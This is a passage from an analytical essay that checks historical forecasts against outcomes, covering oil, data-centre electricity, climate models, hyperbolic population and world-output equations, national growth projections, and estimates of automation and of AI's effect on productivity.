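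Hubbert's paper included a cautionary example from Illinois, where oil output fell for decades after the first discoveries but rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940 after seismic surveys began revealing new fields in 1937. The paper also predicted that world oil production would peak in about 2000, but world output has grown since then. People remember the forecast for the United States because it seemed to come true.

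### Electricity for computers

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the Internet already used 8 per cent of US electricity. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article, which Lovins criticised. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes the two guesses behind the figure, which were that there were at least 100 million devices and that each used hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year. Huber and Mills multiplied these to get 290 billion kilowatt-hours. They put the share for all computers and chips at 13 per cent and projected that it would grow to half of the grid's electricity.

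In December 1999, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* replaced the guesses in Mills's longer report with measurements and better assumptions, which cut his estimate of the Internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, puts the true shares of electricity use at about 1 per cent for the Internet and 3 per cent for all computers.

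Counting devices and multiplying by their power use can work well, so the trouble was wrong inputs. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, the laboratory's 1995 forecast of office equipment's energy use in 2000 was within 15 per cent of the outcome in commercial buildings. People left machines on at night more often than the forecasters expected.

The high projections of data centres' electricity use made in the 2010s came from extrapolation. Mytton, in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, traces most of them to a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler, whose worst case was that communication technology would use 51 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. Other analysts extrapolated from the growth of Internet traffic. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, set out to correct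 claims that data centres' electricity use had doubled in a decade and would soon triple or quadruple.

Estimated data center electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018, while traffic grew elevenfold. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, explains that the number of applications running on servers grew 6.5-fold while the electricity needed for each fell by about 20 per cent a year. After eight years, each application needed about 17 per cent of the original electricity, so total use was about 6.5 × 0.17 = 1.1 times its 2010 level. If electricity per application had fallen by only 10 per cent a year, total use would have almost tripled. Extrapolating from traffic failed because growth in traffic was a poor guide to growth in electricity use.

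Masanet and colleagues also calculated that further efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly flat through the next doubling of demand, if companies and governments pursued them. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice the 2018 figure. Some of the difference may come from the methods, since these totals are estimates that vary between sources. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* lists one estimate of 350 to 500 terawatt-hours for 2021 and another of 240 to 340 for 2022. But in the United States, where the same research group estimated both years, use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023.

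Forecasts of electricity use by AI data centres are too recent to have been tested much. The IEA reports that electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025 across all data centres, in line with its own projections, and by 50 per cent in those that focus on AI. It expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Extending the 17 per cent trend gives about 1,060, so a year or two of new data will hardly show which forecast is more accurate.

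Forecasts for American data centres look more doubtful. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills 2026* (2026) cites Berkeley Lab's projection that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. They used 176 in 2023, so reaching that range would take growth of 13 to 27 per cent a year. Koomey's latest estimate of their share of US electricity is 4.7 per cent, up from 4.4 per cent in 2023. Total US electricity use has risen by little more than 2 per cent a year, so data centres' use has grown by at most about 9 per cent a year, if the two estimates of their share are comparable.

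Levy (2025) reports that some utilities expect to need two or three times as much electricity within a few years. Koomey thinks many utilities are counting projects that nobody will build, because developers approach several utilities about the same data centre. The head of the power company Vistra estimates that these requests may be three to five times too high. Utilities also earn money by building plants and selling more power, so they have little reason to doubt high forecasts. Koomey was right about the earlier scares, but this time he expects fast growth in the near term and says that nobody knows what will happen after that.

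### Projections of global warming

Climate scientists have a better record, starting with estimates made before climate science was a field. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, got about 2°C. Today's best estimate is about 3°C, so Arrhenius's figure was about twice as high as it should have been and Callendar's was about two-thirds of it. Arrhenius was much further off about emissions, because he thought the doubling would take about 3,000 years at the rate people were then burning coal.

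Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these two kinds of error in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. The earliest came from simple models with little more than a projected path for carbon dioxide and an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to it. In a first comparison of projected and observed warming, ten projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool.

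They then divided warming by forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause. For both the model and the real world they calculated

implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the temperature change, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling. A model with good physics should match the real value even if its authors misjudged future emissions. By this test 14 of the 17 were consistent.

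The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their most plausible scenario overestimated warming by 54 per cent, partly because its forcing rose 27 per cent too fast, mainly from methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Critics have used the projection to argue that climate models exaggerate warming.

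The improvement from 10 to 14 makes the physics look slightly better than it was, because past forcing is uncertain and this makes the second test easier to pass. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Several projections from the 1970s also gave the right temperatures because two errors offset each other. Leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide made the projected warming too small, and assuming that the oceans heat up instantly made it too large.

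Even so, these early models correctly predicted warming when extrapolating the trend would have predicted more cooling. When the models were published, scientists thought that the world had been cooling for several decades.

Craig and colleagues borrow a set of conditions that explains much of the contrast between warming forecasts and energy forecasts. A model can give trustworthy predictions if its subject is observable, if there are ample data, and if the relationships in it stay the same over time and when conditions outside the model change. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way in every decade, but people changed how they used energy after 1973, and drillers later changed how they extracted oil. Climate modellers also had to guess at human behaviour when they projected emissions, and most overestimated future carbon dioxide, with some projecting that it would rise twice as fast as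 it did.

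## Models of accelerating growth in population and world output

In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in *Doomsday*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people were alive at the time. Economists have since built similar equations for world output, and some of these give dates for infinite output that are still in the future.

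### The equation of 1960

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. This produces the S-shaped logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that can't do so compete with one another for food. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at reducing hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate could *rise* with the population N:

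growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants to be estimated from data. Multiplying the growth rate by N gives the number of people added each year:

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with b = 1/k. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a/k) × (t₀ − t)

The right-hand side falls linearly to zero at the date t₀, and the left-hand side can only be zero if N is infinite. Solving for N gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

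Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding those that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical deviation of 7 per cent. Since k is almost exactly 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that by this formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

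The exact day, November 13, was a joke. According to the population biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), it was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The paper also asserts that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures show only that fits to older data would have roughly agreed with the 1960 fit. They are not a back-test, because there was no outcome to compare the predictions with.

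### Its record from 1960 to 2026

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error | Growth per year in the equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.1 times too low | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 1.1 times too low | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 times too high | 3.7% | 1.3% |
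| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high | 14% | 1.0% |

The acceleration that the equation describes lasted less than ten years after publication. Actual population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the late 1960s, when the equation implied only 1.7 per cent, and then began to fall. From the early 1970s the population grew more slowly than the equation predicted. But the population was already above the predicted level, and it stayed there until about 1994, so the error was visible in the growth rates about two decades before it was visible in the totals.

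Since then population growth has been close to linear, not even exponential. WORLD's *Wrong again* dates the third billion to 1960, the fourth to 1974 and the fifth to 1987. The next three came in 1999, 2011 and 2022. Each billion after the fourth took eleven to thirteen years to add.

TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the idea to get attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and says von Foerster expected some limit to keep the population within bounds. The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on past growth continuing. But the paper also contains real forecasts. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding a population on this path for at least three more generations. It also describes holding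 the population steady as an extraordinarily difficult task for a control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat", that would have to cut the average family to just over two children. Families have since shrunk to almost that size, in most countries without any such mechanism.

### The dispute with demographers

Critics wrote to the journal *Science* within months. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, summarise the objections as the outlandish conclusion, the lack of a supporting model and a suspicious simplicity. Demographers project births, deaths and migration separately. They also had the theory of the demographic transition, which holds that modernisation lowers death rates first and birth rates later. On this view, the rapid growth of the 1950s came from a temporary gap between the two rates.

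The theory did not specify how long the gap would last. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, points out that fertility in Mexico stayed high long after it should have fallen, judging by the country's income, schooling and urbanisation. He had compared 1,000 population forecasts with the later figures and found ample room for improvement. Thousands of new research articles had not made forecasts better, partly because a forecaster who wants to use literacy to predict births must first predict literacy. Keyfitz also complains that demographers called their figures projections while everyone used them as forecasts, and that demographers gave high and low variants without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them.

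The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby became the equation's main defender. His *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 letter to *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1990 he compared the dispute to a scientific revolution. He argued that demographers assumed stability and looked only at fertility and mortality, while natural scientists saw instability and took account of people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources.

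He had some grounds for this. In 1951 the highest of the United Nations' projections for 1980 was 3.6 billion. The equation gives 4.0 billion, and the actual figure was 4.4 billion. But demographers improved quickly. The United Nations' central projection of 1958 was 3.8 billion for 1975, which was 6 per cent too low, and 6.3 billion for 2000, which was 2 per cent too high. The equation, published two years later in *Doomsday*, missed by about 12 per cent in both years, including 1975, when it was supposedly doing well.

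By the time Umpleby wrote his letter, demographers were also right about the direction of change. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) describes growth as slowing and correctly predicts that the population would reach six billion at the turn of the century. According to Schwartz's *World Population Climbs to Five Billion*, the World Population Institute forecast in 1986 that there would be three billion more people by 2020. That implies a total of about eight billion, very close to the actual population.

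### Why the pattern broke

For most of history, better technology meant more food, fewer deaths and more surviving children. In the twentieth century it also began to mean fewer births. Keyfitz cites research linking lower fertility to literacy and to lower infant mortality. Schooling makes children more expensive and leaves them less time to work, so parents gain less from having many. He also writes that women in richer countries increasingly wanted careers and incomes of their own. Globally, average births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two.

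The fall has gone further than most forecasters expected. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026) cites United Nations figures that 131 of 237 countries and areas have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population steady. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reports in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056.

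Von Foerster's equation has no term for births. It holds only if whatever made larger populations grow faster in the past continues to do so, and fitting its three parameters more carefully could not have revealed that this relationship was about to reverse.

Two physics-style re-analyses from 2025 find that the hyperbola fits well, but over a much shorter period than two thousand years. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that it fits from about 1700 to 2000, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030, and that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues get a good fit from about 1680 to 1966. They put the break 34 years earlier than Yakovenko largely because they examine growth rates instead of population totals.

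Both papers also go on to fit a new curve to the slowdown. Yakovenko's is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

in its simplest form, where C is a constant. It peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast is already in trouble. His data show 8.06 billion people in 2023, and at the recent increase of about 70 million a year the total would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The steep decline is also a product of the formula, which is symmetrical about its peak and has no births in it either.

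### A larger model: *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a book based on a computer model called World3. World3 used more than a hundred equations, compared with von Foerster's one, to link population, industrial output, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources such as oil and metals. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, output and population grow until resources become scarce, then collapse during the twenty-first century. The book also presents runs with more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth.

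The book's extra detail did not make its near-term population figures more accurate. It projected around 7 billion people by 2000 if trends at the time continued, almost the same figure as the 1960 equation gave, so its error was about as large.

Supporters of the *Limits to Growth* model emphasise the overall shape of its curves. Graham Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than they matched two of the more optimistic runs. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used later data and an updated version of the model. The data most closely matched a run with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. These two runs had not yet diverged far enough for the data to separate them.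 Agreement with the data so far is therefore weak evidence that a collapse is coming, since the model's least alarming runs also show decades of growth first.

Critics at the University of Sussex objected in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the collapse in World3 depended on the assumptions that demand would grow exponentially and the limits would stay almost fixed. If technology steadily raised the limits too, by finding resources and cutting pollution, the collapse was postponed or disappeared. Hubbert's oil forecast eventually failed because better drilling raised a limit in this way.

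World3 includes the fall in birth rates as people grow richer, which von Foerster's 1960 equation leaves out. But its size makes its accuracy hard to judge. Von Foerster's curve had clearly failed by 2000, whereas World3 has about a dozen runs and many adjustable assumptions, so some version of it resembles almost any history up to now.

### From population to world output

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave von Foerster's idea an economic explanation. More people have more ideas, and ideas can be shared by everyone at no extra cost. If each person is equally likely to invent something, technology A grows at a rate proportional to the population:

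(dA/dt)/A = g × N

Kremer then assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population rises whenever technology allows until people are back at subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × N^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Holding output per person constant makes N proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so that

(dN/dt)/N = (g/(1 − α)) × N

The growth rate is again proportional to the population, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer found that this relationship roughly held in estimates from a million years ago until the twentieth century. His full model accounts for the later change by having people choose smaller families once they become rich enough, so it need not produce an infinity.

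His best evidence, which does not depend on the shape of a growth curve, comes from regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The regions did follow the expected order, with Eurasia and Africa the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The theory could have failed this test, although five regions are a small sample and also differed in crops, animals and climate.

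Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a different kind of curve to two million years of estimated world output. In its simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each term represents a way of life with its own doubling time d. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years or less under industry. The fastest-growing term eventually dominates the others. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that another mode could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days, but two past transitions are little evidence for predicting the timing of a third.

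David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, went back to a single accelerating process but added random shocks, so that the model would give a range of futures. Without the shocks, it is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y

where s, B and δ are fitted constants. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B came out at about 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He read it as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and could accelerate or collapse.

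The growth-rate check that revealed the problem with the 1960 equation also works here. Without the shocks and the small δ term, a curve that reaches infinity in T years must now be growing by 1/(B × T) a year. To reach infinity 28 years after 2019, world output had to be growing by 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but it was growing by about 3 per cent, more slowly than in the 1960s. Starting the same curve at 3 per cent moves the infinity to about 2080, and even that assumes growth begins to accelerate again at once.

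### Could AI restore accelerating growth?

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. This feedback broke down when fertility fell, because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that AI could restore it. If AI systems can do nearly everything that workers do, a society can use its extra output to build more of them, and they can produce both goods and ideas. Davidson defined explosive growth as at least 30 per cent a year, which is about ten times the current rate and would double output in under three years. He judged it plausible this century.

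A small model shows how this would work. Let X be the total stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. Output is A × X, and society invests a share s of it in more machines, so that

(dX/dt)/X = s × A

With AI workers, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and so doubles output. With a fixed human workforce, doubling capital raises output by only about 26 per cent if capital's exponent is one third. Growth with AI workers is exponential if the level of technology, A, stays constant. If AI workers also keep improving the technology, A rises and so does the growth rate.

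Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that the AI workforce could expand very fast, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. They consider nine counterarguments and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

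The most serious of the counterarguments concerns bottlenecks. Suppose that AI takes over 90 per cent of tasks and the rest still need people, with every task essential. All the workers can move to the remaining tenth, so output can rise tenfold and then stops there. This limits how far output rises, though not how fast. A tenfold rise over eight years would still be 33 per cent a year. Other bottlenecks do affect speed, such as power stations that take years to build, experiments that can't be hurried and governments that restrict the technology. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would slow the rise in A. (Estimates of AI's effect on output over the next decade mostly come from other models and are far lower.)

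The historical record adds less to this argument than the long data series suggest. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that population estimates for the distant past are very uncertain and that the case for smooth acceleration depends heavily on the Industrial Revolution. Early population estimates differ widely. The 1960 paper's equation gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, and it fit the paper's population estimates so closely that they could not have been far from that figure. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put the population in Roman times at about 200 million, and find that it stayed there for over 500 years. Early figures for world output are even less certain, because researchers derive them largely from population and a guess at income per person.

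The predicted date depends as much on the choice of curve as on the data. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used population figures up to 2000 and assumed that population would become infinite in 2030, 2040 or 2050. They could fit a curve for each date by using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Hanson's sum of exponentials never becomes infinite. A forecaster could therefore pick almost any date this century, or none, and still claim support from two thousand years of data.

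The case for AI-driven acceleration therefore rests mainly on the mechanism, especially on whether machines can do the last few tasks that still need people. A hyperbola fitted to past data contains no information about that, just as von Foerster's contained none about birth rates.

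## Simple economic models of national growth, automation and AI

Economists usually forecast growth for single countries over a few decades, with models that split output into contributions from labour, capital and technology. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with actual growth. Economists have since used similar arithmetic to estimate how much AI will raise productivity, but most of those estimates can't be fully checked until the 2030s.

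### Textbook forecasts of Soviet output

In 1961 Paul Samuelson estimated in his economics textbook that Soviet output was about half of American output and growing faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), Samuelson projected that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. If an economy is half the size of another and its annual growth rate is higher by d, it catches up in about 0.69/d years, so those dates imply that Soviet growth was ahead by 3.0 or 1.9 percentage points a year.

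A lead of that size would have raised Soviet output to between 72 and 89 per cent of American output by 1980. But Samuelson's 1980 edition moved the dates for catching up to 2002 and 2012, almost as far off as they had been in 1961. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that American textbooks from 1960 to 1980 reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States but an unchanged ratio between the two economies. *Samuelson Et Al. Goofed on Soviet Union Because of Their Models* (Consulting by RPM, 2010) quotes an account of Campbell McConnell's rival textbook, which put Soviet output at half of American output in 1963 and again in the 1990 edition. The growth rates and the ratios could not both be right, and readers could have noticed this by comparing two editions. The Soviet Union had not caught up when it broke up in 1991.

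McConnell explained the faster growth by the large share of output that the Soviet Union invested. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* quotes the economist Brad DeLong's version of the reasoning, which starts from the equation Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ. But that equation doesn't justify extrapolating fast growth, because extra capital adds less and less output. If α is one third, a country that doubles the share of output it invests eventually produces about 41 per cent more than it otherwise would, and then grows no faster than before. Doubling its share would have lifted the Soviet Union from half of American output to about 70 per cent, so to overtake the United States it also needed to catch up in technology.

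Levy and Peart trace the optimism partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner paid more attention in their textbooks to how Soviet institutions worked, and avoided the mistake.

### The BRICs model of 2003

In *Dreaming With BRICs*, a Goldman Sachs report, Wilson and Purushothaman (2003) projected the growth of Brazil, Russia, India and China using a model in which growth slows as a country gets richer. They took workforce growth from population projections and capital growth from an assumed investment rate. They also assumed that technology improves faster in countries further behind the rich economies, and that currencies rise with productivity. Rising currencies accounted for about a third of the projected increase in GDP measured in dollars.

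The report calls the results of simple extrapolation "silly". If China kept growing by 8 per cent a year, its economy would be three times the size of the American one by 2030 and 25 times by 2050. The model instead projected that China's growth would slow to 7.2 per cent a year in 2005–2010 and 5.0 per cent in 2015–2020, and that its economy would overtake that of the United States in 2041.

The report's figures implied that China's GDP would be about 48 per cent of America's in 2022. In a later review for VoxEU, Goldman Sachs economists put the actual figure close to 80 per cent, so the projection was too low by a factor of about 1.7. India was the fifth-largest economy in 2022, as the 2003 figures implied. Goldman Sachs (2005) reported that all four countries had grown faster than it first projected. But Brazil and Russia later fell well short of the bank's 2011 projections.

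Wilson and Purushothaman had also tested the model on eleven countries from 1960 to 2000. Its growth rates were about right for the richer countries, too high for India, Brazil and Argentina, and too low for some Asian economies. This was easier than real forecasting because they used the actual population figures. The test was still a fair guide to the kinds of error to expect, since the model went on to underestimate China and the bank's later projections overestimated Brazil.

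### Regression to the mean

A simpler rule needs no figures for investment or technology. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that a country's growth in one decade has been a poor guide to its growth in the next, with correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36 since the 1950s. The basic form of their rule is

forecast growth = m + β × (g − m)

The forecast for a country's growth is m + β(g − m), where g is its recent growth in income per head, m is the world average, and β is the share of the difference that persists. Extrapolation sets β to 1, but in past data it is about 0.2 to 0.3. Income per head in China grew by 9.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, and the world average is about 2 per cent. With β at 0.24, the forecast for China is 2 + 0.24 × 7.7, or about 3.9 per cent a year.

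Professional forecasters expected more persistence than this. In the International Monetary Fund's October 2013 forecasts, β was about 0.48, nearly twice the 0.26 that Pritchett and Summers found over a comparable earlier period.

The table compares several forecasts with approximate official growth figures for 2013–2023. One version of the rule adds a term for poorer countries' tendency to catch up, and another also accounts for country size.

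| Forecast of yearly growth in income per head | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–2010 continues | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| OECD forecast for 2011–2030 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Regression to the mean, with catch-up | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Regression to the mean, with catch-up and country size | 2.8–3.3% | 3.0–3.7% |
| Official figures, 2013–2023 | about 5.5% | about 5% |

Growth slowed in both countries, and the forecast from extrapolation was far too high for China. The forecasts from both versions of the rule were too low, although the version without country size came close. Pritchett and Summers had also found that booms persist more than slumps. With their β of 0.44 for fast-growing countries, they got about 5 per cent for China and 3.8 per cent for India.

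The rule would have done much worse a decade earlier. China was growing by 8 per cent a year in 2003, so the rule would have given a forecast of about 4 per cent. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7 per cent was much closer to what happened, and plain extrapolation was closer still. One long boom doesn't refute a rule estimated from as many as 142 countries, especially a boom that people discuss because it was so unusual. A forecaster who applies the rule only to famous booms should expect it to look less accurate than it is.

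### Ranges for long-run growth

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated how uncertain long-run growth is, using both an expert survey and a statistical model of long-run trends. Their main estimate was that world income per head would grow by 2.1 per cent a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, growth at that rate multiplies income by 6.5, while growth one standard deviation lower multiplies it by about 2.4 and one standard deviation higher by about 17. They concluded that growth was much more uncertain than climate studies usually assumed.

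Nobody can score those ranges for decades, but similar methods have done well on older data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) used simple statistical models to forecast growth in many countries up to 50 years ahead, with ranges that should contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. For GDP per head and labour productivity, the ranges from several models came close to that rate in the typical country. By contrast, the US Social Security Administration makes projections up to 75 years ahead without a formal model, and NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* notes that most of the agency's projections have no formal measure of uncertainty.

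Like the trend rules for energy costs, these models base their ranges on past variation. If AI changes growth more than anything in the past data did, the ranges will be too narrow.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, which they defined as a probability above 70 per cent. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then described 702 occupations with nine variables from a US government database. The variables measured abilities that computers lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 was automatable.

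Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could technically do 47 per cent of jobs after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, and their model leaves out wages, regulation and the cost of the machines. It also treats each occupation as a single unit. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported, which vary widely within an occupation, and put the share at about 9 per cent for the United States.

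In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD reported that employment across 21 countries rose by 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones from 2012 to 2019. They used a related OECD measure of risk, so this is only an indirect test of the 2013 estimates. It suggests that such models, like Dawes's crude formulas, can be fairly good at ranking, even if the headline percentage is a poor guide to job losses.

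*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes Frey and Osborne's framework as still the standard baseline for classifying occupations. But the original ranking may not hold for generative AI. The model rated writers and graphic designers as low risk because it counted originality as a barrier to automation, but AI systems now produce text and images on request.

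### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, over ten years. It used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which making a task cheaper benefits the economy in proportion to the task's share of output. If a task makes up 1 per cent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a tenth, productivity rises by 0.1 per cent.

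Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the calculation as a product of four factors:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9 per cent of GDP.
- Using AI would be profitable in 23 per cent of them, which leaves 4.6 per cent of GDP.
- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of those tasks.
- Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost, so the total saving per task is about 15 per cent.

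The product of 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 is 0.007, so productivity would be 0.7 per cent higher after ten years. That adds only 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers not to mistake the ten-year total of 0.71 per cent for 0.71 points a year, a rate its writer would find plausible.

Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55 per cent because the early experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a system to learn from.

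### Why other estimates are higher

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got an answer nearly ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

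On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap and profitability for a third. Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require. Studies that examined individual tasks got 18.5 to 19.9 per cent. A similar choice separates Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent from the estimate of 9 per cent. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the share of jobs exposed to AI was close to the share of GDP exposed to it.

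Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. The 23 per cent figure comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast implies that AI will not get cheaper. They assumed that computing costs would keep falling by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent after a decade. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 per cent.

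The cost savings differ because Acemoglu averaged gains of 14 per cent for customer service workers and 40 per cent for analysts, while Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for customer service and added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent. Acemoglu left that experiment out because he considered its task too narrow.

All three of Aghion and Bunel's changes raise the estimate, which suggests that their errors may be correlated, as with the Drake equation. They get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by setting every input low and then every input high.

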